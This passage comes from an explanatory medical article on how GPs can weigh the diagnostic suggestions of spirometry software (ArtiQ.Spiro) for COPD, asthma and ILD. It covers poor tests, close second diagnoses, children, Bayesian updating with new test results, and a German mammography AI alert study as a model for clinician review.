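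Pauker and Kassirer designed the formula for a doctor who has no further test available. It also assumes that the harm and benefit do not depend on the probability, which is not true when doctors define a disease by the event they are trying to prevent, such as a second blood clot. The probability must include everything the doctor knows, without counting anything twice. If the software has already used the patient's smoking history, the doctor should not raise the probability again because the patient smokes.

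### Seven situations

A doctor can reasonably accept the software's suggestion when the test was done well, the suggested disease has a high probability, no other disease has a similar probability, and the patient's history fits. A typical example is a 66-year-old who has smoked for 40 years, coughs every morning, and has an FEV1/FVC ratio of 0.52 and an 81% probability of COPD according to the software. Even then, NICE recommends confirming COPD with spirometry after a bronchodilator.

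The table lists situations when a doctor should be more careful. The advice on age follows ArtiQ.Spiro's approved use. The rest is mostly inference, because researchers have measured how often the software or the test is wrong but have not tested whether patients do better when doctors follow the advice.

| Situation | What to do | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor-quality test | Repeat it before using the suggestion | A short blow can hide obstruction | Strong for repeating the test, weak for withholding the suggestion |
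| Close second diagnosis | Keep both open and order the test that separates them | The right disease is often second or third on the list | Moderate, from one London study and the Leuven experiment |
| Normal test in suspected asthma | Do not rule out asthma | Asthma varies from day to day | Strong |
| Suggested ILD in someone who may be healthy | Look for other signs, then repeat the test or refer | The software often gives healthy people this label | Moderate, since London had only 30 healthy patients |
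| Patient under 18 | Use the quality grade and pattern only | ArtiQ.Spiro has approval to suggest diagnoses only for adults | Clear as a rule, but little data on accuracy in children |
| A scan, blood eosinophils or exhaled nitric oxide that the software never saw | Combine it with the suggestion, and override if it settles the question | The software's probability leaves it out | Strong for the tests, weak for how doctors combine them |
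| High-probability suggestion against an unsure reader | Check the inputs, then lean towards the software or refer | An unsure reader is more often wrong | Indirect, mostly from breast screening |

**Poor-quality tests.** The London results do not justify withholding the software's suggestion after a poor test. Repeating the blow is still worthwhile, because a better measurement helps both the doctor and the software. If the patient cannot do better, the doctor can treat the suggestion as weak evidence.

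**A close second diagnosis.** When the software was wrong about a London patient with a lung disease, the right category usually came second or third out of six. Counting COPD as found when it was among the top two suggestions raised sensitivity from 84.0% to 90.6%, but lowered specificity from 86.8% to 75.6%. By these figures, the wider rule picks out 100 more patients, of whom 36 have COPD. That justifies testing them again, but not diagnosing them all with COPD. How small a gap counts as "close" is a matter of judgement. When the software missed COPD, it typically ranked it third, so checking only the top two would still miss many of these patients.

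**Normal tests and asthma.** Doctors should give less weight to a "normal" label from the software in a first assessment, because most of the newly referred Belgian patients with asthma had no obstruction. In London, the software called only 6 of 107 patients with asthma normal, probably because most had abnormal lung function on the day. NICE notes that a series of tests over time may be more accurate than one. A doctor should not delay treatment for someone who is acutely unwell to get a better test.

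When the software suggests ILD in someone who may be healthy, the doctor should listen for crackles at the base of the lungs, ask about breathlessness and work with dusts, and consider whether obesity explains a low FVC. They should not simply dismiss the suggestion, since in Sunderland the software caught two cases of ILD that the clinicians had missed. NICE points out that spirometry is not part of the diagnostic pathway for ILD, so confirming it takes other tests, such as a scan.

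**Patients under 18.** When a doctor suspects asthma in a patient aged 5 to 16, NICE recommends measuring exhaled nitric oxide first, then doing spirometry with a bronchodilator if the nitric oxide is not raised or the test is unavailable.

**Evidence the software never saw.** A doctor can use the software's probability as a starting estimate and update it with a new test. Suppose the software gives asthma a probability of 30%, and the patient then has a high nitric oxide reading, which is five times as common in people with asthma as in people without it. The odds rise from 3:7 to 15:7, a probability of about 68%. This figure is reliable only if the 30% was, and if the nitric oxide reading adds information that the spirometry did not already contain. Some findings hold regardless of the software's estimate. If a scan shows extensive scarring, the patient has scarring even if the software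 gives COPD a probability of 70%, and may have both diseases.

When the software makes a high-probability suggestion and the doctor is unsure, the best evidence from practice comes from breast screening in Germany. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists who used the AI first read each mammogram without seeing the areas it had marked as suspicious. If they judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted them to look again. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

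Radiologists who had just judged a scan normal changed their minds about half the time when the software alerted them, and about one in five of the alerts they accepted turned out to be cancer. The alert was useful partly because it was rare and came after the radiologist's own reading. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the study was not randomised. Some rejected alerts may also have been cancers.

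A lung function program could work the same way, with the doctor recording a diagnosis first and seeing an alert only when a high-probability suggestion disagrees with it. The alert would not give a GP a marked area to look at again, so the GP should first check that the height, age and smoking history are correct and that the blows were good enough. If they are, and the GP has no strong reason for the original diagnosis, the software's suggestion is more likely to be right, provided that its probabilities are well calibrated for similar patients. If the choice affects treatment, the GP should order a test that distinguishes between the two diagnoses or ask a specialist.
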